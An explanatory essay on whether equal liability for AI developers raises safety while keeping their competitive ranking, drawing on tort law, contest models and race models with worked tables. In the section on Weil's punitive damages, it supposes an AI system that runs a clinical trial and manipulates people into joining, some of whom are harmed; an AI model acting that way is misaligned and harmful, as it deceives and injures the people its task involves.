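# Equal liability for all domestic AI developers as a minimum safety standard that keeps their ranking

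## What equal liability is and what it is supposed to leave unchanged

Equal liability means that every AI developer in a country must pay for the harm it causes on the same terms as its rivals. The usual argument for such a rule is that victims deserve compensation. A second argument is that the rule makes cutting safety work more expensive for all developers at once, so none loses its place in the race by being careful. Liability then works like a common minimum standard of safety. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, describes supporters of the second argument, who think that liability is necessary for a "race to the top" in safety and security. Some critics think that equal rules favour established developers, and others think that they favour developers with little to lose. Most of the law in dispute is US law.

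### The developer's problem

Safety work on an advanced AI model includes testing it for dangerous abilities, training it to behave as its makers intend, and guarding it against theft. All of this takes time, staff and computing power that the developer could spend on a stronger model. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as intended). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that Anthropic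 has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. This is Anthropic's own account, but it shows what the company thinks it gives up by being careful.

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of making the opposite choice. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), they allege that the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google's Gemini by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

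One developer's carelessness can also spread to others. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn of a "contagion effect", in which competitive pressure from one irresponsible company weakens the others' reasons to be careful. This is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back.

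The usual solution is a common rule, meaning a restraint that binds every competitor. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei similarly argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers would gain time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage if they slowed down together. He added that some forms of coordination are legally difficult for companies to arrange and will need government support. Liability looks attractive because a court can apply the same rule to all competitors without their agreement.

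### How liability enters the choice

Tort law lets people sue those who have harmed them. The state prosecutes crimes as offences against the public, but in a tort case, as *Introduction to Tort Law* explains, the victim or the victim's family sues, and a defendant who loses usually owes money.

Liability is supposed to change behaviour before any harm occurs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants stronger liability for AI developers, explains how with the example of a car trip in AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Even without liability, drivers consider the money and time a trip takes, because both are their own, but the risk of hitting a pedestrian falls mostly on someone else. If drivers have to pay for the injuries they cause, they have a reason to consider that risk too, and to put the phone away, or stay at home if the trip isn't worth it.

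The relevant quantity for a developer is expected liability, which is the chance of causing a harm times the damages the developer would actually pay for it. Suppose a developer could save $60 million by skipping a month of testing, but doing so would add a 1% chance of a $10 billion harm. (In 2024 Weil understood $10 billion to be about the most that liability insurance policies would cover.) If the developer would have to pay for the harm in full, skipping the testing adds $100 million in expected liability. That turns the $60 million saving into an average loss of $40 million, so the developer will skip the testing only if reaching the market a month earlier is worth more than $40 million. The cost of cutting safety is what a developer gives up for each unit of safety work it skips, including expected liability.

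### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation even if the cage was a good one. Weil gives the tiger example in *Your AI Breaks It?* and argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI systems the same way.

Under negligence, people have to pay only for harm they cause by taking less than reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian while texting has to pay, but one who was sober, attentive and within the speed limit usually doesn't. Due care is the level of care a court requires, and for a driver it consists roughly of those three things. Developers have no such list in advance. Under California's standard instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's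 situation, and courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence.

Economists define due care more sharply. In the model that Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out, *x* is the cost of the care someone takes, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* is the loss if an accident happens. The total cost to society is

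*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

Due care is the *x* that minimizes this sum, where one more dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected loss. Under strict liability, a person who can pay in full bears the whole sum and so has a reason to take due care. Under negligence, a person who takes due care is not liable and bears only *x*.

Negligence and strict liability differ most in how they treat the decision to do something risky at all. Ramakrishnan imagines a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, yet few judges would let a jury call it negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to count the extra risk as a cost. Weil expects the decision to train and release a poorly understood model to escape negligence liability in much the same way. Ramakrishnan disagrees and points out that courts have said a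 drug company can be negligent simply by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

Equal liability could take either form. On Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers under existing law. However, some states may come to treat AI models as products, and bills such as the federal AI LEAD Act would write product-liability principles into statute. Amodei prefers a rule based on fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wants companies to answer for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", in addition to safety regulation.

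### Exposure and judgment-proof developers

A developer that is liable for a harm may not end up paying for it. A developer's exposure is the share of the harm it causes that it would actually have to pay for. A hit-and-run driver who is never traced, even a rich one, has zero exposure. Similarly, van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which developer's model it was. Expected liability is therefore the chance of the harm, times its size, times the developer's exposure.

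A person or company is judgment-proof if it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages a court could award. In Shavell's example, someone who owns $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way. They would pay only 30% of the damages for the larger accident. A company is in the same position when the damages exceed its assets. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) observe in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the research organisation RAND, that a developer's total assets limit its exposure, so it may have too little reason to take due care.

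Ramakrishnan illustrates the effect with an imaginary developer that owns $5 billion, could cause $200 billion in harm, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show the cost of each programme plus the expected liability under a strict rule, first if the developer could pay the full $200 billion and then if it has only $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Its cost | Chance of the harm | Total if able to pay in full | Total with $5 billion |
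|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The developer that can pay in full does best with the comprehensive programme. The one with $5 billion does best with the basic programme, under which the harm is ten times more likely. Ramakrishnan uses these figures to defend a negligence rule, under which the poorer developer could hope to escape liability altogether by choosing a better programme, if a court gave it credit for doing so.

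### Equal rules, equal payments and equal burdens

Two neighbours live under the same rule, which makes owners pay for any harm their dogs do. One has a placid spaniel and the other has a dog that bites. The rule is equal, but the second neighbour will pay much more. If both dogs bite and each owner owes $2,000, the payments are equal, but the poorer owner has to sell the car to pay a sum the richer one hardly notices.

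Much of the dispute over equal liability concerns these distinctions. The rule is meant to produce unequal payments. The legal research institute LawAI sees an advantage in liability that "scales automatically with the risk", so that a developer with a more dangerous model should expect to pay more under the same rule. Unequal burdens are less welcome. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) attributes to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier the worry that a patchwork of state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Even if each state treated large and small developers identically, the small ones would have fewer lawyers to keep up with fifty bodies of law.

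### What "keeping the ranking" could mean

Suppose developers A, B and C have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of being the first to build a much stronger system. A liability rule that changed those chances to 45%, 35% and 20% would keep their ranking but halve the gap between A and B, from 20 percentage points to 10.

Market share is also separate from ranking. B might have the most paying customers today while A has the best chance of leading, and a rule that raised B's prices could drive customers away without making A less likely to finish first. The rule might also put some developers out of business. If C closed, A would still be ahead of B, but the loss of a developer would matter to anyone who cares about competition.

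In the argument about races, the ranking is the order of developers by their chance of leading. The argument covers only this order, not the gaps between developers, their market shares or how many there are. The gaps still matter, because a small difference in burden can reverse the order of close rivals. For example, a developer with a one-month lead loses it if liability delays that developer six weeks more than its nearest rival.

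### The argument in four steps

1. A developer that skips safety work keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the added risk. Liability makes the developer pay for the harm, which raises its cost of cutting safety. The assumption is that exposure is high enough to matter: victims can trace the harm and win in court, the developer has the money to pay, and the people who run it take the prospect seriously.

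2. Since the rule is the same for every developer, the cost of cutting safety rises for all of them at once, and by a similar amount. This assumes that the developers resemble one another in assets, insurance, the risks they create and how far the law reaches them, so that an equal rule comes close to an equal burden.

3. Each developer then does more safety work and can expect its rivals to do more as well, so being careful no longer means falling behind. The assumption here is that position in the race depends on relative speed, as in economists' contest models, where each rival's chance of a prize depends on its effort and ability relative to the others', and that the extra work slows everyone about equally.

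4. Safety therefore rises across the country while the order of its developers stays the same, as it would if the government had set a minimum standard that no developer could go below. This assumes that a duty to pay for harm holds developers to a shared minimum, and that none of them would rather cut safety and accept the bill.

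## The case that equal liability raises safety and keeps the same leader

No one appears to have defended together all four steps of the argument that equal liability makes all developers safer and leaves the same one in front, so it has to be assembled from separate work. Supporters of liability argue that developers should pay for the harm they cause, but they say little about who would stay ahead. Economists who model AI races have shown that restraining every competitor does far more than restraining one, but they usually have restraints other than lawsuits in mind.

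### Why Weil wants developers to pay

Weil (2024) makes the general case for liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He argues that liability acts directly on what he sees as the core problem, which is that other people bear most of the risk developers take. He therefore disagrees with Van der Merwe and colleagues, who regard tort law as a stopgap until regulators write better rules.

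In 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models. Anthropic wanted a developer to share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall materially contributed to the harm. Weil objected that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so best practice may not be good enough. A developer could apply every known safeguard and still release a model that helps an attacker shut down a city's power grid. The responsible choice might then be to wait for better safeguards. Negligence liability gives a developer little reason to wait. Strict liability gives it a strong reason to wait and a reason to use what it knows about its own models, which Weil thinks is far more than a regulator knows.

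Weil doesn't expect strong liability to slow development much in ordinary cases. This part of his case matters most to the argument about races, because a developer in a race can fall behind if it waits. If the benefits of a new model clearly exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover the expected damages and continue at roughly the same pace. Liability would start to hold developers back only when expected damages come close to the benefits, which is when Weil thinks society should want them to hesitate.

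Catastrophes are harder to handle through liability, because a bankrupt company can't pay and the courts themselves might stop functioning. Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is small enough to compensate, but the system's behaviour suggests that things could have gone much worse, so the court would also make the company pay for the larger disaster it risked. The size of the harms this approach can cover depends on how common near misses are. If there are 1,000 for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable one. If the largest insurable harm is $10 billion, that limit is $10 trillion,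 but it falls to $100 billion if there are only ten near misses per catastrophe.

Weil also worries that tort law will develop too slowly. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he points out that American courts make most tort law case by case and can't announce in advance how they will decide. If AI advances quickly, developers may make the most dangerous decisions before the first serious cases are over. He therefore favors legislation and has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York. Under these bills, a developer would be strictly liable when its system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that no user or other intermediary intended the outcome or could reasonably have anticipated it. A statute suits the race argument better than gradual case law because every developer it covers learns the rule at the same time.

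Weil is more cautious about the race itself. In a post for LawAI, he allows that winner-take-all races may distort the market in ways that the usual case for liability doesn't fully capture. He gives the example of Meta's release of Llama 3.1, a model whose parameters anyone could download, which plausibly helped other developers catch up with the leaders. If a leading developer responds by rushing out a careless product that hurts someone, the victim can sue that developer but has no plausible case against Meta for having hurried it. Liability makes developers pay for their own accidents but not for the pressure they put on each other, so if it eases the race, it does so only by making it more expensive to rush.

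### Why a shared danger is not enough

Developers in a race might not be careful even though a catastrophe would ruin them too. Tan (2025) explains why in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals decide when to release an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. Whoever goes first takes nearly the whole prize, but an unsafe system ruins both. The expected loss from ruin is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, however large it is.

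For example, suppose that a release costs 10, works safely half the time, and otherwise costs each player 100. Going first beats coming second once the prize is worth 20, because a 50% chance of 20 covers the cost of 10. But the release loses money on average until the prize is worth 120. If the prize is between 20 and 120, each player would rather make a losing bet than let the other make it. Now suppose that whoever releases an unsafe system must also pay 50. Unlike the 100, this is money that only the player that goes first can owe, so the prize has to reach 70 before going first beats coming second.

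Tan's version of liability is a deposit rather than an ordinary lawsuit. Each player would hand over capital before releasing a system and forfeit it if the system had no independent safety certificate. To remove the distortion entirely, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that no one could post that much against a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still help. He also warns that if winning brings total strategic dominance, a player might willingly forfeit the deposit. His two players are identical, so the model can't show which of them would stay ahead.

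*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) comes closest to arguing that liability could ease the race because it binds every rival. Friedman proposes that if one leading developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the others would cover the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. Each developer would then lose money through its rivals' carelessness, so it would have a reason to monitor them and even share safety tools. His proposal goes further than equal liability, and he makes no claim about the ranking either.

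### A two-firm contest

The ranking claim follows most easily from a contest model. The version below is an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real company. Two firms compete for a prize worth *V*. Firm 1 has ability *a*₁ and skips an amount *x*₁ of safety work, and Firm 2 has *a*₂ and *x*₂. Skipping safety work makes a firm faster, and it helps an able firm more than a weak one. Firm 1 wins with probability

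*a*₁*x*₁ / (*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂),

and Firm 2 wins otherwise. The cost of cutting safety is *k* per unit for both firms. Firm 1 therefore chooses *x*₁ to maximize *V* times its chance of winning, minus *kx*₁.

A firm keeps skipping safety work until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. Write *S* for the sum *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂. One more unit raises Firm 1's chance of winning by *a*₁*a*₂*x*₂/*S*², so Firm 1 stops where

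*V* · *a*₁*a*₂*x*₂/*S*² = *k*.

Firm 2 stops where *V* · *a*₁*a*₂*x*₁/*S*² = *k*. Both conditions hold only if *x*₁ = *x*₂, so the firms skip the same amount even though their abilities differ. Solving for that amount gives

*x* = *a*₁*a*₂*V* / ((*a*₁ + *a*₂)²*k*).

A higher *k* lowers *x*. Both firms skip the same amount, so *x* cancels out of the probability of winning and the odds stay at *a*₁ : *a*₂ for any *k*.

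In this example, the firms have abilities of 3 and 2, and the prize is 100. The table shows what happens when a liability rule raises *k* from 1 to 1.5 for both firms and when the leader alone cuts back by the same amount.

| Situation | Leader skips | Rival skips | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability (*k* = 1) | 24 | 24 | 60% |
| Equal liability (*k* = 1.5) | 16 | 16 | 60% |
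| Leader alone cuts back to 16 (*k* = 1) | 16 | 25 | 49% |

Equal liability makes both firms skip a third less safety work and leaves the odds of winning at 60 to 40. If the leader alone makes the same change, it falls slightly behind, and its rival skips a little more than before. This is the race argument at its strongest, because the leader loses its place only when it makes the change alone.

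The rule doesn't reduce the firms' expected profits. Each firm spends 24 on skipping safety work, buying 24 units at a cost of 1 without liability or 16 units at 1.5 with it. The leader's expected profit is 60 − 24 = 36 in both cases, and its rival's is 16. That would give developers a reason to accept a common rule while refusing to hold back alone. Profits stay exactly the same because of this particular formula, though, and a real developer would also have legal bills.

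If one firm had less exposure than the other, its *k* would be lower and the odds would move in its favour.

### When the rivals' own costs differ

Even without liability, firms lose something by skipping safety work. A developer that sells to banks might lose more customers over an unsafe model than one that sells to hobbyists. Suppose the two firms are equally able, but each unit of skipped safety work costs the hobbyists' supplier 1 and the banks' supplier 2. The hobbyists' supplier then skips twice as much, about 22 units against 11, and wins with a probability of 67%.

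An equal expected liability of 1 per unit raises the costs to 2 and 3, and the firms then skip 12 and 8 units. Both are safer, and the hobbyists' supplier is still ahead, but its chance of winning drops to 60% because the charge doubles its cost and raises its rival's by only half. A larger equal charge would bring the odds closer to even but would not reverse them, as long as the firms' abilities are equal.

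With unequal abilities, the order can change too. Suppose the costs stay at 1 and 2, but the hobbyists' supplier has an ability of 2 and the banks' supplier has an ability of 3. Without liability, the hobbyists' supplier leads with 57%, only because cutting safety costs it less. A charge of 1 makes the race a tie, and a charge of 2 puts the banks' supplier ahead with 53%. An equal rule can therefore make a developer lose its lead if that lead came from a lower cost of cutting safety. Many supporters of liability would be pleased with that result, even though it changes the ranking.

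A liability rule would preserve the odds exactly if it raised each firm's cost by the same percentage. But courts base damages on the harm, which has no fixed relation to what a developer was already losing in sales or reputation.

### One developer's restraint and a rule for all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of slowing down together. The paper models a limit on research speed, not liability, and its inputs are scenario assumptions.

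Three identical developers divide their computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5%, and each developer chooses a fixed share for research on stronger models. The race starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research ends the race sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three stand to gain. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chances of winning it. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

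When the three developers race, each puts half its computing power into research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, research falls to 0.06% of computing power, the race takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The prize for winning causes most of this difference. A developer that slows down alone gives up part of its chance of winning, but when all three slow down equally, each still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

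Gan then compares a limit that only one developer adopts with the same limit applied to every developer. When only one holds back, its rivals are free to respond.

| Limit on research (share of computing power) | Rivals' share if only one developer adopts it | Chance of catastrophe, one developer | Chance of catastrophe, all developers | Share of the common rule's benefit that one developer achieves |
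|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A developer acting alone achieves less than a third of what the common rule would. By Gan's formulas, a developer that limits itself to 5% also finishes more than a year behind its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to roughly one in seven. If it limits itself to 0.06%, its chance is about 1%.

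One of Gan's variations comes close to liability, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. Normally each developer counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, because the rest falls on its two rivals. In the variation, each developer counts all of it but still competes for the prize. Research then drops from 50% to 3.1% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 33%. This achieves about 60% of the common rule's improvement without limiting anyone's speed. Even then, each developer counts only the danger to the three developers' stakes, so liability to the public could in principle do more. It would do less if developers expected to pay only part of the damages.

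A rule that requires more safety work without penalizing haste achieves less. If every developer had to give 25% of its computing power to safety research, the three would respond by raising the share for research on stronger models to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Liability should prevent some of this response, because a developer pays for harm caused by haste as well as harm caused by too little testing.

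Gan's three developers are identical, so none of them has a lead to lose. Support for the ranking claim comes from the formula for the odds, which depends only on the differences between finishing dates. A rule that delays every developer by three months therefore leaves their chances unchanged. A rule that doubles how long everything takes would turn a three-month lead into a six-month lead, which in a race between two would raise the leader's chance from 56% to 61%. Gan also notes that when everyone complies equally, a developer that secretly speeds up still improves its odds.

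The numbers deserve little weight. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The finding that the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe is more secure, since it depends only on a prize that rewards speed and a danger that falls partly on others.

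### Whether the order is what matters

Even if equal liability keeps the ranking, the ranking may be the wrong thing to care about. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which the danger can go from slight to almost certain while the ranking stays the same.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams' enmity *e* measures how much they mind losing. At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

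When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. If its lead in capability is Δ and its safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level of *s* − Δ. The runner-up's payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 30%, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 10%. The same team wins in both cases, but the chance of disaster is 70% in the first and 90% in the second.

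More rivals usually increase the danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. If *e* = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. However, extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four.

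The gap between developers can also disappear without any change in their order. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Both firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, and in between either pattern can last. Firms that bore some of society's losses would find it easier to hold back, which favors liability. But when they hold back, the leader moves ahead to a chosen distance and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, so the two may end up level.

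A wide gap also has dangers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a simplified race where unsafe choices helped them catch up. Players who were behind were more inclined to make those choices. Since the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model is careless when its rival is close, and these players were careless when they were far behind, it would be hard to choose a gap that keeps both the leader and its rival careful.

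Supporters of equal liability can reply that they care about keeping the ranking only because developers are afraid of losing their place, and that a rule which doesn't threaten that place removes developers' main reason for resisting extra safety work. They can add that a commitment which binds every rival can make the leader safer without changing its lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows this for a different commitment, under which every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits. The firms then have less to gain from winning, so they mind losing less. For example, with *e* = 1 and a leader that is 0.3 ahead, the leader's safety level rises from 30% to 45% if all the firms pledge half the prize to causes that they value half as much as their own profits.

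Liability can go into the same model. Suppose the winner must pay damages *d* if its AI causes a disaster, where the prize is worth 1. If the runner-up overtakes the leader, it takes on that risk as well. Its payoff from overtaking is now (1 + *d*)(*s* − Δ) − *d*, and setting this equal to (1 − *e*)*s* gives the leader's new safety level:

*s* = ((1 + *d*)Δ + *d*) / (*e* + *d*),

up to a maximum of 1. The same team still wins. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, damages worth a tenth of the prize raise the safety level from 30% to 39%, and damages as large as the prize raise it to 80%. Even two perfectly matched teams, which would otherwise take no precautions at all, would go up to 50% if the damages equalled the prize. Equal liability can therefore make close rivals much safer, but the large improvements require damages on the scale of the prize itself, and a court would have to collect them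 from a company whose AI had just caused a disaster.

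## The case that equal liability favours established developers

In the contest models, a developer's liability costs are higher only if it skips more safety work. In practice, developers also have to pay for lawyers, record-keeping and following changes in the law, and these costs depend little on how careful they are. A start-up may need almost as much of this work as a company a hundred times its size. Critics conclude that applying one rule to everyone burdens small and new developers most, and so protects established ones.

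### Frazier on small developers and state laws

Legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns against a patchwork of state liability rules in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). State legislatures and Congress were then considering more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them in the states. Developers sell the same model nationwide, so each new state law adds legal work. The bills also use phrases such as "unreasonable risk", whose meaning for AI is unsettled. Frazier writes that large labs have compliance teams for this work, while smaller developers may lack the money and expertise. He also fears that states without enough trained staff will enforce their laws unevenly, or most harshly against small companies that struggle to comply. He wants Congress to prevent the states from creating fifty different regimes.

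Many of these burdens come from regulation, and developers would bear them even if nobody ever sued. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, complains that the tech giants' compliance departments dwarf entire start-ups, but this complaint is also about regulation.

In R Street's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* (November 2025), Frazier and his co-author expect only the largest companies to withstand lawsuits, while others settle weak claims or withdraw their products. One company may build a model, a second adapt it and a third sell the product, and none can tell in advance how a court would divide the blame. A lawsuit may therefore involve years of arguments over internal documents and expert evidence. The paper gives no figures for what AI developers spend on lawsuits, so any estimate of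 the effect's size would be a guess.

### Weil's answer

Weil replied to Frazier's first article within days. He thinks the patchwork problem is much smaller for liability than for regulation, because the basic principles of negligence are similar in every state. In his view, strict liability avoids the problem entirely, because it doesn't require developers to take specific precautions that could differ from state to state. Weil also sees a case for a single federal liability rule.

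A single national rule is a good answer to the complaint about fifty sets of rules, but a small developer would still face the cost of a lawsuit. Strict liability should make cases shorter, since nobody has to argue about reasonable care. The two sides could still fight over whether the AI caused the harm and how large the damages should be. Under Weil's Rhode Island bill, they could also fight over whether the user might have foreseen what the system did. A small developer could win on all these points and still be badly hurt by the legal fees.

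### Ball on the cost and uncertainty of lawsuits

Dean Ball's objection to tort law concerns the whole industry, including its largest companies. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce a precedent that other companies can follow. Juries can also give very different awards for similar harms. He expects judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI to write the first real safety standards, in whichever cases happen to reach them. He fears that one bad ruling could set American AI back by far more than a month.

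Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives an example of how much awards can vary. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a school groundskeeper who developed cancer and sued Monsanto over its weedkiller Roundup, a sum reduced to $21 million after several appeals. A large developer could pay either amount. A start-up might go bankrupt before it could appeal, although bankruptcy would also spare it most of the bill. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy raises a similar concern about upstarts that can't insure themselves as the richest companies can, but notes that such concerns arose in many other industries and the legal system generally allowed the lawsuits anyway.

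However, Ball also gives a reason to expect more lawsuits against large developers than small ones. Suing is expensive, so plaintiffs prefer a defendant with a lot of money. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he imagines a start-up that turns another company's model into a sales agent. A struggling business buys the agent and tells it to be more aggressive, and the agent starts to defame competitors. The business, the start-up and the model's developer might all share the blame, but the developer probably has the most money. Ball makes the same argument about Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on a model from Anthropic. If a company had used Manus and hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm.

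A lawsuit is therefore more dangerous to a small developer, but a small developer is less likely to be sued. Neither Ball nor Frazier estimates which effect is larger. It probably depends on the type of case, because when a start-up sells its own model directly, there is no richer company to sue instead.

They also disagree about how much of the money is wasted. Ball reports that roughly half of what courts award reaches the victims, while Frazier and his co-author say that lawyers and administration take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar. Ball would let developers avoid much of this waste by joining a voluntary scheme in which private bodies audit their safety practices once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer over its customers' misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Small developers would gain certainty, but they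 would also have to pay for audits, which may cost them as much as they cost large developers.

A reader of Hyperdimensional replied to Ball that legal costs are usually a heavier burden on victims than on developers. On this view, the remedy for expensive lawsuits is to make them cheaper, since excusing careless developers would leave victims to bear the loss. Cheaper lawsuits would also help small developers defend themselves, but they would encourage more people to sue.

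### Safety research and the number of customers

Safety research resembles a legal department in that its cost depends little on sales. A developer that has learned how to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks can use the method for a million customers almost as cheaply as for a thousand. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, study how liability affects this kind of spending. The firms in their model are strictly liable. They first choose how much effort to put into safety, at an upfront cost of *t* per unit, and then choose how much to produce. Consider a single firm with *N* customers who each buy *q* units of its product. If one more unit of safety effort saves the firm *s* on every product it sells, after any increase in production costs, the firm keeps adding effort until

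*Nqs* = *t*.

A firm with more customers puts more effort into safety, because every improvement saves it money on more sales. When more firms share the market, each sells less and puts in less effort. The model assumes that competing firms are identical, so it can't directly compare large firms with small ones, but the same reasoning suggests that a developer with few sales will put less effort into safety.

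For example, suppose a testing programme costs $50 million and lowers a developer's expected liability by $1 per user. A developer with 100 million users saves $100 million, so it buys the programme, at 50 cents per user. A developer with 10 million users would save only $10 million, so it skips the programme and bears the extra $1 per user in expected liability, twice what the larger developer pays to avoid it. The smaller developer's product is also more dangerous, which may drive away some of its customers.

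This argument works best for harms that grow with sales, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. A thief who steals an AI model can do the same damage however many customers it had. Liability for theft would therefore give large and small developers an equally strong reason to guard their models, though the small ones would have to recover the cost from fewer customers. The economic model also includes an effect that supports the case for liability. If a small developer leaves the market, the remaining firms sell more and so have more reason to invest in safety.

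### A two-firm market

In a hypothetical market, two firms sell the same product at a price of 10 minus their total output. The leader can make a unit for 1 and its rival can make one for 2. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. If liability adds the same charge, *c*, to the cost of every unit, the leader produces (10 − *c*)/3 units and its rival produces (7 − *c*)/3.

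| Charge per unit | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 59% | 4.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 64% | 6.3 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The charge never changes the firms' ranking, but it reduces both firms' output by the same number of units, which is a larger proportion of the smaller firm's output. At a charge of 3, the leader's share rises from 59% to 64%. At 7, the rival closes, leaving customers with one supplier and a price more than twice the original.

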